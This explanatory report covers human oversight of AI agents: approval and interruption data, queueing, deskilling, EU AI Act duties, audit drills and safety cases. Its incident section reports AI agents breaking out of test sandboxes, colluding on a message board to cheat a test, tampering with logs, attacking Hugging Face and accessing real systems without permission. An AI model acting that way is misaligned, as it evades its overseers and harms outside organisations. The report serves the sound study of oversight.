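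If an action is irreversible and cannot wait, an organisation should not claim that its overseers could stop it. It has to rely on the gate to refuse the action or to limit how much the agent can do before a person can respond. The measured response time helps to set that limit. If the shop has no hold on payments, its supervisor takes four minutes to respond and it is willing to lose €1,000, the gate should let through no more than €250 a minute. The shop makes only about 27 refunds a day, so hardly any honest customer would have to wait.

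## What oversight looks like in deployed systems and incidents

Records of ordinary use show how people treat oversight controls over months, whereas a drill shows only what a supervisor can do during an arranged test. Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed figures for Claude Code, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

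The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been sound. It is more concerning given the company's experiment, in which 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The rejected plans suggest that the same people do read some of what they are asked to approve. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous plans. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

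A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. An organisation that offers permission prompts as evidence of oversight therefore has to show that its staff left them on. Administrators can set a default mode for everyone, but an auditor would also want to know which mode each session ran in.

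### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how these habits change with experience. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before the automated check became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

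Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the study's footnotes give other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users start that way whether or not they prefer it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more human input. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, which is not typical use.

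A higher interruption rate does not mean better oversight if the need for interruptions has risen even faster. Suppose 6% of newcomers' turns go wrong, compared with 15% for experienced users, whose tasks are harder. If users interrupt only turns that have gone wrong, newcomers who interrupt 5% of all their turns stop 83% of the bad ones, while experienced users who interrupt 9% stop 60%. Anthropic could count how often users interrupted, but not how many turns needed an interruption.

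Most user interruptions of agents probably had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories do not distinguish these from other corrections.

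The study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8% of a sample of almost a million tool calls, appeared irreversible.

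### Warning signs during a run

Someone who watches an agent instead of approving its steps needs a sign of trouble before the damage is done. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on benchmark questions. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

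In one example from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who glanced at the log after ten of those turns would probably have seen the problem.

The study makes live monitoring look more promising than approving single commands, since there was often plenty of time to intervene. But the study covered only failures. Successful runs may contain just as many apparent contradictions, and an overseer who followed up every one might raise many false alarms. In addition, a language model annotated the records, with high confidence in only 38 of them.

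### Harm in flagged sessions

The most direct published comparison of human approval with an automated check is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It covered sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was, on a scale of 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm scoring at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live company database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses the automated check.

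These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm, and the systems flag all 63 in each mode. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions run longer and contain more actions that look odd, the share is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. With different flagging rates, the same percentages could also understate the advantage of auto mode.

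The users were also not a random sample. Auto mode was still opt-in during those months, and the people who chose it may have been more skilled or worked on less sensitive projects.

Errors by the grading model add another uncertainty. If the true share of harmful sessions is *t*, and the model detects all of them but wrongly marks a fraction *f* of the harmless ones, the measured share is

*t + f(1 − t)*

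With *f* at 2%, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, so the share under manual approval would be about eleven times the other, rather than less than three times. If the model instead missed half the harmful sessions in both groups and made no other errors, both true shares would be twice the measured ones and the ratio would stay the same. A model might also err differently in the two groups, for example if it treated a user's click on "approve" as an explicit request.

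Anthropic found the gap at every severity level it tested, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one cut-off but doesn't correct for how the sessions were selected. A convincing comparison would randomly assign users to a mode, draw sessions from everything they did, and have people grade a sample without knowing which mode was used. Without such a comparison, the flagged sessions are weak evidence that the automated check prevents more harm, and almost no evidence of how much more.

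The company also describes cases where auto mode blocked harmful actions by its own agents. One agent had tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. Such a case shows that the check can work on a real system, but it can't be used to estimate how often the check succeeds.

### Too many requests at once

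An overseer who handles each request well may still fail when many arrive together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote operator to confirm that it may cross and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

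Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars kept operating without major problems for some hours. At about 17:00 their requests for help rose well above the usual volume, and at about 17:55 the company suspended its service. Between noon and 23:00, the 829 cars that had driven in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some had other causes, such as congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

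The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, which outsiders relied on to get a car moved. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge for both the slow hotline and the slow remote assistance, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The hotline was therefore a poor backup for remote assistance, because the same emergency slowed both. A state law required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds by 1 July 2026.

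A simple formula shows how busy a team of operators will be:

*share of staff time needed = requests per hour × handling time in hours ÷ number of staff*

Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. The figures in the table are invented. The last row averages a day with one hour of blackout and 23 ordinary hours.

| Period | Requests per hour | Share of staff time needed |
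|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 300 | 25% |
| Blackout hour | 1,800 | 150% |
| Average for the day | 363 | 30% |

By the end of the blackout hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one must wait half an hour. The backlog takes another 40 minutes to clear after the request rate returns to normal. An auditor who saw only the daily average would conclude that the company had more than three times the staff it needed.

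The average is misleading because the requests are not independent. On a normal day, cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, such as an odd junction or a lorry in the way, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem in the same hour. The formula also leaves out the congestion that stopped cars add to, which can hold up other cars. Photographs of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

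KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio is hard to interpret without the number of requests in the worst hour and the time each takes. Myrna Melgar, the city supervisor who chaired the hearing, called the support "adequate for the day-to-day". Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, since the company had about five hours between when the first traffic signals went dark and the surge.

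Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes address the cause, but at the hearing Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges. A drill that simulates the number of requests sent during a blackout would show whether the changes are enough.

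Queues can also form when the average load is well below 100%, because requests arrive unevenly. For a single overseer, if requests arrive at random and the time each takes varies in a similar way, the standard formula from queueing theory gives

*average wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)*

where *u* is the share of her time that the requests need. If the refund supervisor takes five minutes per case and is busy half the time, a case waits five minutes on average. If she is busy 90% of the time, it waits 45 minutes, and about 30% of cases take longer than the shop's one-hour hold on payments, counting the time to handle them.

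Her 27 refunds a day would never keep her that busy. But if a batch of faulty kettles led to 40 doubtful claims in an hour, she would have 200 minutes of work. She would clear 12 claims in that hour, and the last customer would wait well over two hours. To support the intervention claim, the shop has to show that she can handle the largest number of alerts it expects at one time, or that the gate holds every payment until she reviews it.

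### Loss of skill

Even an overseer with enough time for each case may gradually lose the ability to judge cases without the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measures performance by the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth.

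Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

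The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else could have caused the drop. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel to help test this explanation. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but these were rare in both periods.

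*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | AI period, switched off | AI period, switched on | After removal |
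|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | Not studied |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | Not studied | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | Not studied | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed clearly worse after losing access to the AI. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study rules out a very large loss but not a moderate one. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their apparent gain afterwards disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination.

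In the Norwegian study, Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the study is not a strict replication. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to oversight, because a supervisor who works with an AI agent every day, and must judge a case alone when it fails, will not have had months of practice without the agent.

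Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period. Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study of medical AI, the Polish one. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry but not yet established, even in the field that has studied it most closely.

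Mitchell and colleagues extend the worry to AI agents in a position paper of August 2026. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. An overseer of agents has to understand the task, keep track of a long series of actions and doubt plausible results. Using agents gives her less practice at all three. She also tires of routine approvals, so her attention drops well before her skills do. They add that poor oversight could feed back into the models, since developers train them partly on human feedback.

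The argument combines two effects that need different evidence. Attention can lapse within one session and may recover after a break, while skill declines over months. Most of the studies the paper cites for the loss of skill concern other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The rising interruption rate in Claude Code is some evidence against the idea that long use makes people passive, but it does not measure whether they still recognise subtle faults. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses in the interface, staff rotation and regular practice at the underlying work. These measures seem worthwhile even if the loss of skill turns out to be small.

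An organisation could measure the effect on its own staff, but it would need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a supervisor's catch rate from 90% to 80%, the shop would need about 200 planted errors before the fall and another 200 after it. At one planted error per 100 refunds, collecting each set would take two years. Having her judge old cases without the agent's recommendation, in a few dedicated sessions, would be quicker.

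### Agents that acted outside their tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI models accessed real computer systems without permission during tests of their hacking ability. Developers had deliberately removed some of the usual safeguards for these tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do the same. But they do show how an organisation finds out that a limit has failed, and how useful its records are afterwards.

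The largest incident involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had placed the agents in separate sandboxes, which should have isolated them from one another and from the outside world. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised shared message board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators. OpenAI disclosed the break-out on 21 July, so somebody knew by then but may have known earlier. The attack had gone on for several days, so if anyone was watching, they more likely failed to notice it than reacted slowly.

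For METR (2026), two staff members from METR, a research organisation, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they could read a copy of the main board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs, including the models' written reasoning. From these records they could count the participants and establish that the agents had helped one another cheat on the test and that the attack grew out of that effort. They also found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, which is another reason to keep a second record out of agents' reach.

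The investigation was limited in scope and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a somewhat wider range, starting on 26 June, but this excludes a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact the text, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed.

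Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found them by reviewing stored transcripts of its tests. Everyone thought the tests had no internet connection, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the network did not enforce this limit, and Anthropic attributes the connection to a misconfiguration. Trying to reach an outside address at the start of each run, and confirming that the attempt fails, would test such a limit directly.

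Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The first search found three of the four cases now known, so its catch rate was at most 75%. The size of the second search is reassuring only if the method can detect every kind of incident, because searching more transcripts doesn't help find a kind that the method overlooks.

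The transcripts established what the models did more firmly than why they did it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by the end of August, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic's September assessment contradicted its July explanation. The same piece describes a monitor that accepted the model's own reasoning. Claude Code's automated check avoids that weakness because it never reads the agent's explanations.

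Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR is allowed to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. This removes one weakness of the OpenAI investigation, in which OpenAI had set the scope itself.

On 4 August, within days of Anthropic's first disclosure, the UK's AISI reported a different kind of failure in its own tests. Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was deliberately given internet access, so the relevant limit was on what it could do there, and isolation could not have enforced it. Anthropic's September assessment left the incident out. The company planned to analyse those transcripts separately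 and had not yet explained why the model acted as it did.

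## What regulators, auditors and outside evaluators check

After something had gone wrong, Waymo explained its blackout to a regulator and OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' transcripts. Regulators, auditors and evaluators can also ask for evidence in advance. Their choice of evidence matters because many organisations will collect little else. For example, an organisation can satisfy an inspector who asks to see a stop button even if nobody could use it in time.

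### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. The shop's refund agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants would. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the shop bought a screening agent, the provider would have to design it so that people could oversee it, and the shop would have to assign someone to do so.

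Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it has operated and identify situations in which it may pose a risk. The article does not require hash chains or outside witnesses, so a log that its owner could rewrite may still comply. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

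Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use (official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the system must enable its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Only the left-hand column of the table comes from the Act.

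| What the overseer must be able to do | What an inspection could confirm | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She attended a course and has a dashboard | Her catch rate for planted errors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She received a warning about it | How often she follows a wrong recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | The manual explains the scores | How many sample outputs she explains correctly |
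| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | The screen has an override button | How often she overrides wrong decisions and leaves right ones alone |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button exists | The time from alert to safe state in a drill |

Although these describe a person, they are all properties of the system, so a provider could meet them even if the overseer never looks at the screen. Article 26 covers the overseer herself by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Training and authority correspond fairly well to the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. Neither article contains much about competing interests, so a manager could continue to judge the overseer by how quickly she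 clears applications.

Neither article sets a catch rate or a response time. Article 14(5) comes closest to setting a number. It applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. Suppose each person recognises 60% of false matches. If they judge independently, both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair stops 84%. If the second person always agrees with the first, the pair stops only 60%. The Act does not require anyone to check which figure is closer to the pair's actual rate.

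The wording on automation bias is weaker still, because it requires only that the overseer can remain aware of the bias. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students who followed the most bad suggestions also had the most accurate idea of how often the system erred. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk itself. They also point out that the bias depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it, and the provider controls only part of that.

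### Dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. One reason the Commission gave for proposing the delay was that the technical standards were late.

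The standards could supply the detail the Act lacks. Once the Commission has listed a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to that standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, named two drafts that deal with human oversight. One is part of a trustworthiness framework by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The other, ISO/IEC 42105, was then a committee draft, an early stage in the international process. An auditor could use an international standard as guidance, but meeting it would not by itself create the legal presumption.

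For most uses in Annex III apart from biometrics, the provider checks its own system against the requirements, with no outside auditor. An authority can later demand the documents and logs. Whether a provider ever has to measure how well its overseers perform therefore depends heavily on what the final standards require and what authorities request.

### What a brokerage regulator asks about agents

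FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and reason through so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to put a person in the loop, and how to track and restrict agents' actions.

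Of these suggestions, restrictions and tracking support the claim that the system stays within approved limits, and the person in the loop supports the claim that overseers can intervene. The suggestions create no new legal duties and are far less exact than the European trading rule that an alert must come within five seconds. They have some force because FINRA's older, standing rules require a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, to test it, and to report the results to senior management at least once a year. A firm that lets an agent handle customers' orders should therefore expect an examiner to ask how it tested the supervision of that agent, though the examiner would still have to decide what counts as a good result.

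### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, that she has had adequate training and that a stop button exists. This method is inexpensive and familiar, but an arrangement in which the overseer approves everything can pass, because it can still satisfy every item on the list.

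In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and chose the right decisions to override. This measures what the Act is meant to achieve. But Langer and colleagues point out that running the experiment requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether an organisation should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff.

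The number of people or cases an experiment needs depends on the question. Hossain and colleagues used 80 volunteers to compare four displays and still could not tell whether the best one was really better than the runner-up. Testing whether one supervisor stops at least nine out of ten errors is much easier, and 29 planted errors are enough if she catches them all. The shop could mix them with 100 sound refunds to measure her false alarm rate. At five minutes a case, the whole test would take her less than eleven hours.

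A provider with 500 customers cannot test the overseers at every company. It could test the system with a sample of typical overseers, and each deployer could then run a short test on its own staff. This would reduce the need to assume that the sample's results apply elsewhere, because each deployer would be testing its own staff in their own workplace.

Some requirements are hard to check with either method. An experimenter can plant a job application in which the system has misread the candidate's qualifications, and everyone will agree that the overseer should have caught the error. Planting an unfair rejection is harder, because no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always justify its choice in hindsight as the best available.

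As a compromise, they suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss the most worrying case, in which oversight that doesn't work clearly passes the checklist. It seems better to use a checklist only to reject arrangements. No experiment is necessary if the overseer cannot reach the stop button or has no authority to press it, but someone still has to test any arrangement that the checklist doesn't rule out.

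### Reconstructing a single case

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes an exercise that is cheaper than an experiment and harder to pass than a checklist. A regulator or auditor asks for the full record of one recent decision that an AI system influenced, and the organisation has to assemble it within a fixed time, in a form that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end.

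Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints, some of which concern safety. A reviewer asks why the system gave one complaint low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record that links the complaint, the system's output, any human review and the final decision. The reviewer therefore has to rely on the firm's own account of what happened.

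A usable file has four parts. If an examiner asked about the shop's €240 refund, which exceeded the limit of €200 a case, they would contain the following:

- What happened, meaning the customer's message, the agent's request, the gate's decision, the payment and any changes a person made, all with times.
- What was running that day, including the version of the model, its instructions, the gate's rules and the approval for any important change to them.
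- What the decision relied on, such as the order record and the damage report, and where each came from.
- Who was responsible, what she checked, what monitoring showed at the time and what the shop changed afterwards.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with a different time limit where the risk calls for one. He treats a failure as a sign of a gap in the controls, not as proof of wrongdoing, and says the organisation should repair the gap and then retest. A success doesn't show that the agent stayed within its limits, since the shop could produce a perfect file for the €240 refund that proves the agent broke its limit.

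The examiner should choose the refund to be reconstructed, since the shop would tend to pick a well-documented one. She should select it from the payment provider's statement instead of the shop's log, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include refunds missing from it. A few successes are weak evidence that the shop can reconstruct its other refunds. If it could not reconstruct one refund in ten, it would still have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of passing twelve monthly exercises in a row.

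The exercise doesn't fully test the claim that human overseers can intervene, because it shows which supervisor reviewed a case but not whether she would have stopped a bad one. An examiner could test this by asking for the file on a case with a planted error. The same records would show when the supervisor received the case, what was on her screen and whether she stopped it.

### Oversight that nobody can perform

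All these proposals assume that better tests can make oversight rules work. Ben Green (2021) criticizes the rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that most people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies can do harm because having a person oversee a faulty system makes it look acceptable. The agency gets to use the system, and both the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

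For example, suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and a regulator would accept at most 5%. The provider promises that an overseer will correct 60% of these mistakes, which would lower the rate to 4%, so the regulator approves the system. If the overseer corrects only 15%, 8.5% of good applicants are still wrongly rejected. Without the promise of oversight, the regulator would have refused the system, and it would not have affected any of these applicants.

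In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the driver a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. The driver bears some blame, but long stretches of uneventful monitoring wear down almost anyone's attention, and the company that designed her job could have known this.

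Green wants to move the burden of overseeing algorithms to institutions, not to end oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. His objection is therefore strongest against untested oversight, which Article 14 allows.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Johann Laux, 2023) accepts much of the evidence that overseers are unreliable. It argues that democracies have long dealt with unreliable officials by building distrust into their institutions. Officials have to give reasons, serve limited terms, share decisions and answer to courts. Laux proposes similar principles for people who oversee AI. These would help against an overseer who is careless or has the wrong incentives. They would help less when the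 same evidence, such as a convincing photograph of a broken kettle, would mislead every overseer.

Htin looks to negligence law instead. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution although

*B < P × L*

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. If an hour's hold on refunds would cost the shop €2,000 a year, and would prevent a €50,000 loss that has a 5% chance of happening each year, then P × L is €2,500 and the shop should have had the hold. Htin argues that the formula breaks down for AI because nobody knows what an overseer would have to do to prevent a given failure, or how likely the failure is. The law should therefore define the precaution as a set of processes, including interfaces designed for human attention and training in how the system fails.

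Htin's proposal would protect individual overseers from impossible duties, but it would also let companies defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognised framework. One such framework is a list of 36 questions about how people and AI work together. This defence has the same weakness as checklists. Drills and planted errors would suit the formula better because they produce an estimate of P for the particular overseer and system.

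### Safety cases

Companies that develop the most capable AI models increasingly publish arguments that their models are safe enough, and invite outsiders to criticise those arguments. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation call such an argument a *safety case*. It makes a claim about a particular system in a particular use and argues for it from evidence, often by dividing the claim into smaller ones and supporting each with its own evidence.

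The shop could make a small safety case for its daily limit. The claim is that the agent never gets more than €5,000 of refunds approved in a day. The argument is that the gate enforces this limit and every refund has to pass through the gate. The evidence is a mathematical proof for the first part of the argument and, for the second, an inspection showing that only the gate holds the payment password. A critic can accept the proof and still reject the case if the agent has a forgotten login to the voucher tool, because it could then issue refunds without going through the gate.

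Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. One part, on misalignment (when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend), rests on eight numbered claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed.

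Another claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to exist undetected. Four smaller claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed the training to produce bad behaviour, the training of these particular models, and tests of the models themselves. Two of the four are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the larger claim depends on how strong the four are in combination.

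Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and each of the four lines of evidence favours the absence of hidden misalignment by three to one. If the four are independent, the odds become 3⁴, or 81 to one. If they all depend on the assumption that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, the odds may stay close to three to one. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reviewer therefore has to examine the assumptions that the lines of evidence share, as well as each line separately.

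### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic's main conclusion was right, and that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

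A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk of catastrophe even if it is badly misaligned, but this argument weakens as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

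Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check the evidence against the company's records.

METR's other reviews in 2026 show that an evaluator can judge a conclusion differently from the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating research and development was very low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. The evidence included a staff survey that counted a missing response as a negative one. Such an error is small, but only someone with access to the underlying data can find it.

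METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the same kind of risk in the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This matters for oversight because a company that relies on a threshold to trigger stronger precautions has to notice when its models cross it.

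In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that the private version of the August report was also less certain than the public one. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Its private central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures but less informative than "roughly two" would have been.

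### What evaluators may see and publish

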